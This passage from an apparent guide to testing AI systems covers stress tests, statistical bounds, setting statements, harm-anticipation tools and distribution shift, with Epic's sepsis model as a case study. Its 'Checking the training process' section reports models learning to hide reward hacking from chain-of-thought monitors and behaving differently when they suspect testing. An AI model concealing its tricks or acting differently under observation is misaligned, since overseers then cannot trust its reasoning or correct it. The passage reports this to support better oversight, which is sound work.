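In the length test, models chose the edited wrong options 9.47 points more often and the untouched wrong options 2.87 points less often. If the edits had only made the questions harder, the errors should have spread across all the wrong options. Longer options may also sound more plausible, so length is probably not the whole explanation. Experts judged 142 of 150 edits to the answer options medically valid, so a team that uses AI to write its test pairs should expect to discard some.

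Unlike the tests above, a second kind of test changes something that *should* alter the right answer. Gu and colleagues replaced the picture in 40 questions with one that matched a wrong option, making that option correct. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 83.3% to 51.7%, although some of the new pictures may have been harder to read. *MamaBench* (2026) alters clinical details in cases about mothers and children. When GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 had answered the original case correctly, they failed about one in four altered cases. A team needs both kinds of test, because a model that always gave the same answer would pass the first kind.

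All these models now have successors, so the figures are out of date for a current product. The designs are still usable.

The results then have to be compared pair by pair. Suppose the pharmacy chain asks 500 questions about doses, once with the medicine's name spelled correctly and once with a common misspelling:

| | Misspelled: right | Misspelled: wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Correct spelling: right** | 450 | 30 |
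| **Correct spelling: wrong** | 6 | 14 |

Accuracy falls from 480 in 500 (96%) to 456 in 500 (91.2%). The misspelling spoiled 30 of the 480 answers that had been right, or about 6%, and corrected 6 that had been wrong. If spelling made no difference, these 36 changes should divide about evenly between the two directions. Chance alone would produce a split this uneven less than once in 10,000 tests, according to McNemar's test, which Bedi and colleagues also used.

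*Preventing Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Analysis through Intermediate Layer Knowledge Distillation* (2025) uses three test sets that a team could copy for an image classifier. In the first, the suspected cue appears equally often with every diagnosis, so it no longer helps predict the diagnosis. The second has no cue, and the third comes from outside sources. If the cue is a drain, for example, a model that does well on images without drains but badly on images where drains appear at random still relies on them.

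A developer should repeat the whole test on several retrained versions. Suppose five versions have the same held-out score, and misspellings lower their scores by 1, 1, 2, 3 and 13 points. The average drop is 4 points, but the company will release only one version, and its drop could be as small as 1 point or as large as 13. A deployer that can't retrain its supplier's model should run the test again at every update. It should also ask each question several times, because the same model can answer differently between runs.

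The test questions may need checking as well. *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"* (2025) proposes a way to measure how much of an image test a model can answer without the images. The designer divides the questions into groups, trains a text-only model on all the groups but one, and tests it on the group left out. Repeating this for each group gives every question an answer from a model that never trained on it. A high average score means that the test's text contains clues to the answers, so passing the test is weak evidence of vision.

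### How hard to push

To search for failures, Pan, Jian and colleagues (2026), in *Addressing benchmarking gaps in large language models for health and medicine*, built software that alters a medical question and tries a different alteration if the model still answers correctly, for up to five rounds. It had six techniques, such as adding a distracting story or a physiologically impossible detail. They tested each model on 100 questions that it had first answered correctly. The median model ended up wrong on 94% of them, and the most robust, o4-mini, on 69%.

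That 94% is a worst case under persistent attack and doesn't estimate the share of patients who would get a wrong answer. If each attempt had an independent 61% chance of success, three attempts would produce at least one wrong answer 94% of the time, and most of the models failed within one to three rounds. The result matters most where someone has a reason to keep trying, as a person seeking a forged prescription might.

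Tests of how a system handles ordinary customers should alter inputs in ways those customers would. A 2026 review, *Clinical Plausibility in Large Language Model Robustness Testing for Medicine*, warns that robustness tests can diverge from clinical reality, partly because their data may not match routine records in structure and completeness. The pharmacy chain could take its misspellings from real search logs, since invented ones might be too easy, or so strange that failing on them would mean little.

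### What a clean result is worth

Suppose the assistant passes every trial. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of getting through n independent trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean result is the one that would produce it only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. This upper limit, called a 95% upper bound, shrinks slowly:

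| Trials without a failure | 95% upper bound | Failures in a million uses at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 30,000 |
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 100 |

Three hundred trials without a failure are compatible with a failure rate of 1%, or 10,000 failures in a million uses. The true rate may be far lower, even zero, but the test can't show that. A single failure in 300 trials raises the upper bound on the failure rate from 1% to about 1.6%. If the team fixes that failure and reruns the same 300 questions, a clean result does not bring the bound back to 1%, because the team has fitted the system to the test. The team needs new questions. How low the bound must be depends on the stakes and is part of the release decision.

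The formula applies only when trials are independent, and in practice they often aren't. A tester may write 30 questions and produce ten variations of each. If the variations of a question nearly always succeed or fail together, the 300 trials count as only about 30, and the bound is close to 10%. When the results are only partly correlated, statisticians divide the number of trials by 1 + (m − 1)r, where m is the number of variations per question and r is the correlation between their results. With ten variations and a correlation of 0.5, 300 trials count as about 55 independent ones, and the bound is 5.5%. Running one question 20 times causes the same problem, so Wang and colleagues averaged each question's runs before calculating their uncertainty.

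Trials also aren't independent when one tester writes all the questions, many X-rays come from the same patient, or a change in the supplier's model affects every answer at once. Running more trials of the same sort doesn't fix any of these problems. The bound applies only to the mix of cases in the test, so it can be badly wrong for a different hospital or group of customers.

### Checking the training process

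Testers run stress tests on the finished model, but a mistake in training sometimes makes a model look better on the measure they rely on. They can discover such a mistake only by examining how the developer trained the model.

*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes such a mistake at Google. Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it to catch reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score in training by a trick instead of doing the task. In one training run, Google accidentally applied a penalty for such tricks to the written reasoning. A model can avoid that penalty by giving up the tricks or by no longer mentioning them.

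Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) shows that words associated with the tricks became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while signs of the tricks in its solutions became 26% more frequent over the same period. Someone who monitored only the reasoning would have thought the problem was shrinking. The share of tricks that the model used without mentioning them also rose, from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the signs in the solutions are a fair guide to the number of tricks, then for every 100 tricks at the start there were 126 at the end, and the unmentioned ones rose from about 11 to about 46.

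The run was small and not part of any production model. But *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes a description of a comparable run in which the penalty no longer had access to the reasoning. Mentions of the tricks stayed roughly constant in that run, which makes it much more likely that the penalty made the model stop mentioning them in the first. Google cites the episode as a reason for its policy of not penalising what a model writes in its reasoning.

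Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* reports that, in a similar accident, Anthropic exposed Claude Mythos Preview's chain of thought (CoT), the model's written reasoning, to its training signal in about 8% of training episodes, and that this was at least the second such incident at the company. Developers can check for this error by tracing which parts of the output affect each reward or penalty, and by counting tricks in the solutions as well as in the reasoning. A deployer has no access to the training run, but it can ask its supplier whether anyone made these checks and what they found.

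Language models can also behave differently when they suspect they are being tested. This is one reason to make tests resemble real use and to keep monitoring the system after release, though AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warns that such oversight is becoming more difficult.

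## Describing who will use the system, where and for what

To choose realistic stress tests and judge how serious a failure would be, a team must know who will use the system and for what. It should record this in a setting statement, ideally before it builds anything.

### What to write down

The statement covers the system's purpose, its users and the other people it affects, its inputs, its connected tools, the stakes, the human help available and the uses the team has ruled out. Each entry should be specific enough for a tester to act on. For example, a tester can think of questions to try from "customers over 75 who take five medicines and type on a phone", but "adults with health questions" is too vague.

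Teams can easily forget people who are affected by the system but never use it, such as a child whose parent asks about a dose. They may also list human help that is unavailable when users need it. If the pharmacists go home at 8 pm, advice to ask a pharmacist is little help at 2 am. For each use the team rules out, it should record how the system will recognise and respond to that use, because a sentence in the terms of service stops very few people.

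### Khlaaf's operational design domain

Makers of automated cars define an operational design domain because a car that drives itself safely on a motorway in clear weather may be dangerous in a city or in snow. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (Khlaaf, 2023) extends the idea to AI in general.

She argues that most AI audits examine a model's general properties without specifying where anyone will use it. Nobody can estimate how likely or severe a harm would be without knowing the intended use. She contrasts this with aviation, where authorities certify a particular aircraft design against specific requirements rather than a "generic" vehicle for every purpose.

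Khlaaf describes a use under five categories, which become columns in a table of hazards. Suppose the pharmacy assistant gives the standard adult dose of a painkiller to an 82-year-old with kidney disease. The triggering condition is a question that doesn't mention the disease.

| Category | What it covers | Entry for this hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Application | The field of use, such as health, law or finance | Health |
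| Users and agents | People who use the system, oversee it, supply its data or are the subject of its output | The customer; nobody checks the answer |
| Vector | The part of the system through which the harm arises, such as the training data, the model or the interface | Interface: the chat window doesn't ask about age or illness |
| Protected characteristics | Traits such as age, race, disability or language | Age and health status |
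| Assets | What the organisation could lose, such as data, money or staff | Money, through compensation claims |

The team also grades each hazard for severity and frequency, and grades it again after adding a countermeasure.

Under "users and agents", Khlaaf lists nine roles for a "human in the loop" (a person who takes part in the system's work), such as correcting errors, slowing the process down or bearing responsibility. She warns that developers sometimes point to such a person as proof of safety without specifying the role. A team makes this mistake if it writes only "human oversight" in its setting statement.

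Assessors are supposed to consider every category, even one that seems harmless, and how the categories interact. This could lead the pharmacy to ask about age when it would otherwise have thought only about medicines. But Khlaaf's sample subcategories produce roughly 36,000 combinations for one application, so a team has to choose which ones to examine. She leaves estimating likelihood to later research, and she did not test whether teams find more hazards with her categories than without them.

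Defining the conditions a system is designed for also works less well for a chatbot than for a car. A car can measure its speed and often detect rain, so it can tell when it is leaving those conditions. A chatbot has to infer from a customer's words whether a question is out of bounds, and the model's weaknesses affect that judgement too. A written definition also doesn't restrain someone who means harm. The company that supplies a model therefore still has to test for abilities that would be dangerous no matter who used them, whatever use it intends.

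### Models with open-ended uses

A general-purpose language model can draft a poem, a contract or a treatment plan, so its supplier can't list every use in advance. Khlaaf recommends assessing each intended application separately because, she argues, the same hazard can have different causes and consequences in different fields.

*RiskLens* (2026) describes a tool for grouping uses called ExploreGen, which generates possible uses of a technology and sorts them into the risk categories of the EU's AI Act. Grouping makes the work manageable, but broad groups hide large differences, as when "health" includes both a stretching routine and the dose of a blood thinner.

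A supplier can also restrict access, for instance by vetting customers or forbidding medical use in the contract. This narrows the range of uses the supplier has to assess, but it also denies the model to people who would have used it well, and customers can still break the conditions. A supplier has little control over how people use a model once they have downloaded it.

The remaining option is to leave the assessment to deployers, who know their customers better than the supplier does but often know too little about the model. Gao, Zahedi and colleagues (2025), in *AI Failures in the Eyes of the Downstream Developer*, studied people who build software on models that others have trained. They interviewed 16 developers, surveyed 86, and sorted 874 cases from the AI Incident Database by the concerns raised in the interviews. Survey participants agreed most strongly that poor documentation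 and a shortage of staff made failures hard to prevent. One interviewee said that many people choose Meta's models and feel little need to think about ethics. Only three of the 16 interviewees described working out who their users were and what would be sensitive for them.

The developers also did less about misuse than about the model's own behaviour, such as biased or unreliable answers. On a scale from 1 (never) to 4 (a critical priority), testing averaged 3.22 for model behaviour and 2.94 for misuse. Testing for model behaviour was a low priority for 16% of developers, while testing for misuse was a low priority for 27%. Developers reworked their models and systems less often in response to misuse (an average of 2.98) than in response to model behaviour (3.24).

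Of the eight concerns in the survey, irresponsible or unintended use scored lowest for importance, yet it played a part in 30.9% of the incidents. Malicious use played a part in 27.7%. In 15.1% of incidents, Gao and colleagues found both an unreliable model and a use its developers had not intended. A setting statement should reveal this combination of weakness and setting.

The developers rated unintended use 4.21 out of 5 for importance, close to the 4.56 for the highest-rated concern, and 81% called it very or extremely important. The gap in testing is more informative, although it is modest and relies on developers' self-reports. The 30.9% also covers a wide range of cases, including companies that relied too heavily on a system's output, such as one that dismissed employees without any human review.

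### The pharmacy's setting statement

The pharmacy chain might write the following. The details are invented.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Answer adult customers' questions about the doses, side effects and combinations of medicines that the chain sells |
| Users | Customers on the website, often at home and unwell. Some are over 75 and take several medicines |
| Other people affected | Children and relatives for whom customers ask; pharmacists who deal with the consequences |
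| Inputs | Typed questions with misspellings and brand names, sometimes in a mixture of two languages. No photographs or uploaded files |
| Connected tools | The official dose table, which the assistant can read but not change. No access to orders, prescriptions or customers' records |
| Stakes | Usually a wasted purchase or a mild side effect. At worst, a death from an overdose or from stopping a blood thinner |
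| Human help | Nobody checks answers before customers see them. A pharmacist answers the phone from 8 am to 8 pm. At night there is only the emergency number |
| Uses ruled out | Doses for children under 12, advice during pregnancy, diagnosis, and changes to a prescribed treatment. The assistant declines and gives the number that is open at that hour |
| Foreseeable misuse | A parent asks for the adult dose and halves it for a child |
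| Foreseeable misuse | A customer with chest pain asks whether it is a side effect, and waits for a reply instead of calling an ambulance |
| Foreseeable misuse | A care-home worker uses the assistant to settle residents' doses because it is quicker than phoning a pharmacist |
| Malicious misuse | Someone poses as a carer to learn which medicine would make another person drowsy without their noticing |

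The misuse entries show that ruling out a use does little by itself. The assistant can't apply a rule against children's doses when the parent never mentions a child. Testers could look for hints instead, such as a question about whether a tablet splits cleanly. The malicious question is harder to handle because an honest carer might also ask which medicines cause drowsiness. If the assistant refuses everyone, it withholds a safety warning from the people who need it.

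A customer who gets a wrong answer from the assistant may harm one person, but a care-home worker who relies on it every day can repeat the mistake with thirty residents. Before launch, the pharmacy chain could check its search logs and phone records for such uses, since people may already be asking its pharmacists the same questions.

### Imagining what the team would overlook

A team that describes a system's users, setting and purpose on its own will miss things. Researchers have proposed many aids, but it is hard to show that they help teams foresee harm. In a convincing study, teams would predict harms before a launch, and researchers would later count how many of the actual harms the teams had foreseen. Researchers studying these aids have instead counted the ideas people produce, had raters judge those ideas, or asked people what they thought of the aid.

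Checklists and forms are the simplest aid. *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model* (2025), where RAI means "responsible AI", mentions several, including a Microsoft template for reviewing a product before release. In *Assessing AI Impact Assessments* (2023), 38 students worked in teams, each using one of three prominent forms to assess an imaginary video chatbot, either a general one or one that interviewed job applicants. The students reported considering a wider range of issues, but they criticised the forms' format and content. These self-reports are weak evidence that the students would foresee more in a real project.

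*Farsight* (2024) reports a stronger test of a tool that uses a language model. As someone writes instructions for an AI application, the tool shows news of related past incidents and suggests uses, the people each use would affect, and possible harms. The study had 42 Google employees in three groups of 14: one used Farsight, one used a simpler version, and one used a written guide that combined Microsoft's advice with a list of harm types. Before and after using their aid, all participants listed harms for two similar applications without help.

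After using Farsight, people listed 2.42 more harms on average than before. Those who used the simpler version listed 3.00 more, while the written guide made almost no difference (−0.14). Seven raters, who did not know which aid anyone had used, judged how likely and severe the harms were, and found no significant change. But the raters hardly agreed with each other, scoring 0.14 for likelihood and 0.09 for severity on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. With ratings that noisy, the study could have missed a real improvement or decline in quality, so it shows only that people listed more harms.

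It also found that people changed how they searched. Most had begun with the technology's faults, such as a wrong summary. Afterwards more of them began with a person in a situation, such as a student using the summariser for homework, and those who had used Farsight were also more likely to consider misuse. That habit fits the setting statement well, and may be more useful than two or three extra items on a list.

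*AHA!* (Buçinca, Pham and colleagues, 2023) combines common AI failures with the people they might affect and turns each combination into a short scenario. Crowd workers and a language model then describe the harm that could follow. They described 4,113 harms across five applications. The nine professionals interviewed found harms they believed they would have missed, but some feared that reading so many suggestions would become a job in itself. The output seemed useful to them, but the interviews did not measure how well it helps people anticipate harm.

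RiskRAG, another tool of this kind, drafts a report on a model's risks from published model cards and recorded incidents. In a preliminary study for *RiskRAG* (2025), 50 AI developers compared its reports with the risk sections of existing model cards and rated the reports higher on every measure. Many model cards have poor risk sections, but the researchers chose models with relatively full ones. The study shows that developers preferred RiskRAG's reports, but not that the reports would help them anticipate more harm.

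#### Workshops and affected people

Most of these tools are for one person working alone. *When and How AI Should Assist Brainstorming for AI Impact Assessment* (Govers, Šćepanović and Quercia, 2026) tested AI help for groups, with 54 people across ten workshops. Some groups discussed a chatbot companion and others a system for allocating donor kidneys. Half the groups could ask an AI tool for hints, related incidents or help sorting their notes.

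| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot: all ideas (benefits, risks and countermeasures) | 242 | 163 |
| Chatbot: risks only | 96 | 80 |
| Kidney allocation: all ideas | 138 | 98 |
| Kidney allocation: risks only | 46 | 42 |

For the chatbot, raters also judged the risks identified by groups with AI to be more plausible, probable and severe. For kidney allocation, there was no significant difference on these measures. The paper's text reports a 22% increase in ideas for kidney allocation, but the counts in its results table amount to a 41% increase. Most of the extra ideas were benefits and countermeasures, and the number of risks rose by only four. The comparison also included very few groups, with three on each side for the chatbot and two on each side for kidney allocation.

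People who had used the tool for the chatbot felt less anxious and more willing to recommend the chatbot to a friend. A team should be wary of this effect, because listing many risks can make people feel they have dealt with them. Some participants also admitted they were less critical of the tool's suggestions when time was short. Govers and colleagues recommend that groups think for themselves first and turn to AI when they run out of ideas.

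Another difficulty is that designers and product managers often can't follow engineers' plans well enough to criticise them. *AI LEGO* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool in which engineers lay out a plan in blocks, one for each stage of development. Their colleagues then examine each block using a checklist and imaginary users played by a language model. Eighteen practitioners in six teams found 195% more harmful design choices with the tool than with a shared document and Microsoft's guide. Raters also judged the resulting harms more likely to occur, scoring them 1.25 points higher on a four-point scale. This is better evidence of quality than Farsight's, but it comes from six teams and still relies on opinions about what might happen.

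None of this replaces asking the people a system will affect. Govers and colleagues recruited participants through universities and companies, and did not seek out kidney patients. In *ECHO*, Tantalaki, Vei and Vakali (2025) offer a way to involve people outside the profession without a workshop. They write a short scenario for each combination of a bias and a person's role, such as a patient whose group is scarce in the training data. Participants and a language model then choose the harms likely to result. The answers fill a grid showing the expected harms for each bias and role.

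The grids for medical diagnosis and hiring differed, which is a reason not to copy a list of harms from one field to another. The grids record what participants found plausible, and reading about a patient's situation is a poor substitute for experiencing it. The pharmacy chain could give such scenarios to elderly customers and carers and ask what they would do after reading the assistant's answer.

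#### Comparing needed and achievable performance

A team can sometimes see that an idea is unsound before imagining any particular accident. In *AI Mismatches*, Saxena, Jung and colleagues (2025) compare how well a system must perform to be useful and safe with how well it is likely to perform. They drew on 774 cases, 261 of which involved harm, to produce seven grids. Three respectively compare expected with required performance, the frequency of errors with their severity, and the expected gap between groups of people with how much that gap matters. The other four help a team fill these in by covering data quality, missing information, users' tolerance for errors, and how easily someone can detect and correct a mistake.

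One of their examples comes from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which built two systems on similar public records to predict whether a child would enter foster care. The first helps staff decide which reports of mistreatment to investigate. A false alarm can help to break up a family, and a missed case can end in a child's death, so the system has to perform very well, which is unlikely with patchy records. The second, called Hello Baby, identifies parents of newborns who might want support. A false alarm leads to an unnecessary offer that the parents can decline, and families the system misses can still use the services open to everyone, so moderate performance is enough.

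Saxena and colleagues did no user study. They took feedback from about 20 academics, five data scientists and three designers. They themselves applied the grids to cases whose outcomes they already knew, which makes it much easier to place a failed product in the high-risk corner. They also left out deliberate misuse, so the grids would not have produced the last row of the pharmacy's statement.

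The comparison still takes very little effort. The pharmacy assistant must give near-perfect answers about doses because nobody checks them, and in the chain's own test it gave up 9% of its correct answers after one polite objection. The same model might be good enough if pharmacists used it to draft replies and had time to read the drafts properly.

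## Estimating the effect of a new population, place or time

Once a team has described its setting, it can compare the people there with the people in its training and test data. Any distribution shift between the two groups may change the system's results. The team has to estimate the size of that change, which depends on what has shifted.

### Three kinds of shift

Let x stand for the inputs, such as a patient's age and test results, and y for the outcome, such as whether the patient has a disease. P(x) describes how common each input is and P(y) how common each outcome is. P(y|x) is the probability of an outcome for people with particular inputs.

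In *covariate shift*, P(x) changes and P(y|x) stays the same. Suppose a hospital has older patients than the one that supplied the training data, but an 80-year-old with the same test results has the same risk in both. A model that learned this risk correctly is still correct, but a model trained on very few 80-year-olds may have learned it poorly, and its errors about them now matter more. Developers can retrain the model with each old example weighted by P_new(x)/P_old(x), so that a type of patient who is three times as common in the new hospital counts three times as much. Weighting can't help with types of patient who never appeared in the old data, so developers have to collect examples of them.

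In *label shift*, P(y) changes, but people with a given outcome have the same mix of inputs as before, so P(x|y) stays the same. Flu is rarer in summer, for example, but may cause the same symptoms. The remedy is to convert each predicted probability into odds and multiply it by the new odds of the disease divided by the old odds. Suppose a model from a hospital where 10% of patients have a disease gives someone a 30% risk, and a clinic where 2% have it wants to use the model:

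(0.30/0.70) × (0.02/0.98) / (0.10/0.90) ≈ 0.079

Odds of 0.079 are a probability of about 7%. P(y|x) has changed here too, but only by a factor that the team can calculate without retraining.

In *concept shift*, P(y|x) changes in a way that the new outcome rate doesn't account for. If regulators halve the recommended dose of a medicine, the pharmacy assistant's old answer becomes wrong even though customers ask the same question. Fixing this requires new, correct answers, either as training data or in an updated dose table.

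Moving to another country can have the same effect. *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (2026) reports that IBM publicised how often the recommendations of its cancer-treatment adviser, Watson for Oncology, matched those of a specialist panel, with a figure of up to 96% for lung cancer. A Korean study of colon cancer found 48.9% agreement. Guidelines and insurance cover differed between countries, so the right treatment for the same patient could differ too. But local rules don't explain the whole gap, because the two figures concern different cancers and the Korean figure rose to 65.8% under a looser definition of agreement.

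Choosing the wrong remedy can make predictions worse. A hospital with older patients will have more disease, which can look like label shift. If the model already gives older patients higher risks, raising every prediction to match the higher rate counts their age twice. After a concept shift, reweighting old examples only trains the model further on outdated answers. A team that mistakes label shift for concept shift may retrain on a small local dataset and get a worse model than the odds correction would have produced.

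A team can see a change in the inputs without knowing any outcomes, but it needs some outcomes to choose a remedy. It can first check whether about 20% of the patients given a risk of about 20% have the disease, and repeat this at other risk levels. If the rates match the predictions, covariate shift is enough to explain the change. If they don't, the team can compare the scores of sick patients in the two places, and do the same for healthy patients. If both groups score as they did before, the cause is probably label shift. Otherwise, the relation between the inputs and the disease has probably changed. Real changes are often mixtures, so these checks can suggest a main cause but don't prove it.

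### The same alarm where the disease is rarer

Label shift can make an alarm much less useful even when the model works exactly as before. Suppose a model flags 80% of people who have a disease (its sensitivity) and correctly does not flag 90% of people who don't (its specificity).

| Per 1,000 patients | 10% have the disease | 2% have the disease |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with the disease | 100 | 20 |
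| Correct alarms | 80 | 16 |
| Patients without the disease | 900 | 980 |
| False alarms | 90 | 98 |
| Positive predictive value | 80/170 = 47% | 16/114 = 14% |

In general, with prevalence meaning the share of people who have the disease:

positive predictive value = (sensitivity × prevalence) / (sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence))

Staff at the first hospital get about one false alarm for each correct one, and staff at the second get six. To keep the positive predictive value at 47%, the second hospital would need a specificity of 98.2% at the same sensitivity. Raising the score at which the alarm goes off increases specificity, but the alarm then misses more sick patients.

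The calculation assumes that sensitivity and specificity stay the same, but they often change. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, tested a widely used alert for sepsis, a condition in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. Sepsis occurred in 0.7% of hospital stays by patients under 34 and 7.0% of stays by patients over 69. With the alert's overall sensitivity and specificity, the formula predicts positive predictive values of about 3% for the younger group and 27% for the older one. The real values were 23% and 14%. The alert flagged about a third of the older patients who did not have sepsis, but fewer than one in 100 of the younger ones. The 23% is imprecise because the younger group had only 54 cases of sepsis, but a hospital that relied on the formula would have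 wrongly expected the higher value in older patients. A hospital needs to measure sensitivity and specificity on its own patients.

### Epic's first sepsis model

That alert comes from Epic Systems, whose medical-records software serves 54% of patients in the United States, according to University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024). Researchers have tested both versions of the alert in many hospitals, so it is an unusually well-documented example of what happens when a model is used in a new place.

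Most of these tests report the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Suppose two patients with sepsis score 8 and 5, and three without it score 6, 3 and 1. The patient with sepsis scores higher in five of the six pairs, so the AUC is 5/6, or 0.83. The AUC depends only on how the scores rank patients, so it would still be 0.83 if the model halved every score, although the predicted risks would be very different. The AUC also doesn't depend on how common sepsis is, so it can't reveal a fall in positive predictive value like the one in the table.

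It also leaves out staffing. *Deployment of AI-Assisted Interventions* (2026) used data from 85,160 hospital visits in New York to show that a model with a higher AUC can do less good than one with a lower AUC when staff have time for only some alerts.

Epic built version 1 of its sepsis model on data from three health systems. It was a form of logistic regression with fixed coefficients, so each input had the same weight in every hospital. Bennett, Russell and colleagues, including an Epic employee, tested it at five Colorado hospitals. In *Accuracy of the Epic Sepsis Prediction Model in a Regional Health System* (2019), they reported an AUC of 0.73, compared with 0.62 for the hospitals' existing warning score. But patients typically reached the alert threshold seven hours after their first lactate test, a blood test doctors use when they suspect sepsis.

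Hundreds of hospitals adopted Epic's sepsis prediction model, for which the company reported AUCs of 0.76 to 0.83. In 2021, researchers at the University of Michigan measured an AUC of 0.63 across nearly 40,000 hospital stays. The alert missed two-thirds of sepsis cases, and only 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis. University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* attributes the gap in AUC to how sepsis was defined. Epic had identified cases from billing codes and dated their onset to when clinicians acted. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but its definition was imprecise and of little clinical use.

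Timing turned out to matter even more. Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, took 77,582 stays at Michigan and measured the model three times, each time leaving out more of the later scores:

| Scores included | AUC | Sepsis cases flagged | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scores until discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
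| Only those before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only those before clinicians also ordered any test or treatment for sepsis | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

The model's inputs included medicines and laboratory tests, so a doctor who suspected sepsis could raise the score by ordering them, which is a form of data leakage. In 85% of sepsis cases, clinicians had ordered a relevant test or treatment before the patient met the formal criteria. On the scores that could have given clinicians new information, the model ranked patients no better than chance.

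Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues (2024), in *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model*, found a similar problem in two Houston emergency departments. Only 7.6% of alerts were followed by sepsis within six hours. Counting sepsis at any time during the stay raised the figure to 31%, but half of those alerts came after the sepsis had begun.

Tuttle and colleagues report AUCs of 0.47 to 0.83 from external tests of version 1. Much of this range reflects different ways of measuring rather than variation between hospitals. The 0.47 is Kamran and colleagues' result for scores before treatment, and the 0.83 comes from a study that identified sepsis from diagnosis codes. A hospital that compares a vendor's figure with its own should first check that both use the same definition of the outcome and the same time cut-off.

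#### A sudden change in 2020

COVID-19 changed the mix of patients in hospitals within weeks. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) compared the third week before each health system's first case with the third week after it. The share of patients who set off an alert each day rose from 9% to 21%. The number of patients fell by 35% as hospitals cancelled planned operations, yet daily alerts rose from 953 to 1,363. The University of Michigan paused its alerts after nurses complained.

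The missing patients explain only part of the rise. Even if none of them would have set off an alert, 953 alerts among the remaining 6,634 patients would be 14%. The rest must come from patients who were sicker or had different illnesses. Nobody measured whether the extra alerts were correct, so the figures can't show whether the relation between symptoms and sepsis also changed.

### Version 2 and local training

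Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022. Epic told Becker's Hospital Review, for *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm*, that development had begun in February 2021, before the critical Michigan study appeared that June. Version 2 combines many small decision trees, uses a newer international definition of sepsis (Sepsis-3), and lets each hospital train the model on its own past patients.

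In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested the model on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems, all of which had trained it locally. They report that 95 organisations with 731 hospitals used version 2 by August 2025, while more than 100 organisations still used version 1. To compare the four health systems fairly, they set the threshold in each so that the alert caught 60% of sepsis cases.

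| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory (Atlanta) | MetroHealth (Cleveland) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visits with sepsis | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| AUC per visit | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Threshold that catches 60% | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Positive predictive value per visit | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Alerts for each case of sepsis in the next 12 hours | 35 | 26 | 22 | 21 |

Version 2 did better than version 1 in every system. On the same patients, version 1 had AUCs of 0.65 to 0.84. Version 2 kept most of its accuracy, with AUCs of 0.80 to 0.90, when the researchers counted only scores from before clinicians acted.

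Most alerts were still false, and a threshold chosen at one hospital can work poorly at another. If Michigan had used Emory's threshold of 37, it would have caught fewer than 60% of its sepsis cases. Michigan also had more sepsis than Emory, but the model's positive predictive value was about half as high there because it flagged 17% of patients without sepsis, compared with 6% at Emory.

The 60% figure also excludes some patients. Epic advises against using scores from the first hour unless a blood count is available, so the researchers excluded patients who met the criteria for sepsis before then. At Michigan, these patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases, so the threshold caught 60% of the remaining 70%, or about 42% of all cases.

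The higher AUCs at Emory and MetroHealth may reflect their patients more than the model. Half of all visits there lasted about five hours or less, and people who soon go home are easy to tell apart from people with sepsis. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) reports this effect within one Massachusetts health system, where the AUC was 0.89 for all visits but 0.75 among patients admitted to hospital from the emergency department. The 0.75 is more relevant to a ward that plans to use the alert.

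It is also unclear how much of the improvement comes from local training, because Wong and colleagues had no copy of version 2 without it for comparison. Tuttle and colleagues tested such a copy at three hospitals near Boston and found an AUC of 0.86 per patient, within the range of the locally trained models. The patients were different, so this is weak evidence, but it suggests that the new design and definition accounted for part of the improvement.

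### Per patient or per prediction

Epic's model produces a new score every 15 minutes. Researchers can evaluate it *per patient*, keeping only the highest relevant score from each stay, or *per prediction*, judging every score by whether sepsis followed within a set time. Suppose a patient has high scores throughout a stay and develops sepsis on the fourth day. This counts as one success per patient, but in a per-prediction evaluation with a four-hour limit, all 288 scores from the first three days count as false alarms.

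Tuttle and colleagues calculated both from the same 31,951 hospital stays:

| | Per patient | Per prediction |
|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.86 | 0.62 |
| Positive predictive value | 14.5% | 4% |
| False alerts for each correct one | 6 | 24 |

They argue that the per-patient AUC is too favourable. For patients with sepsis, it uses the highest score in the eight hours before onset, so it ignores earlier false alarms. For patients without sepsis, it uses the highest score from the whole stay, but half of those stays lasted less than five hours, which left little time for a false alarm.

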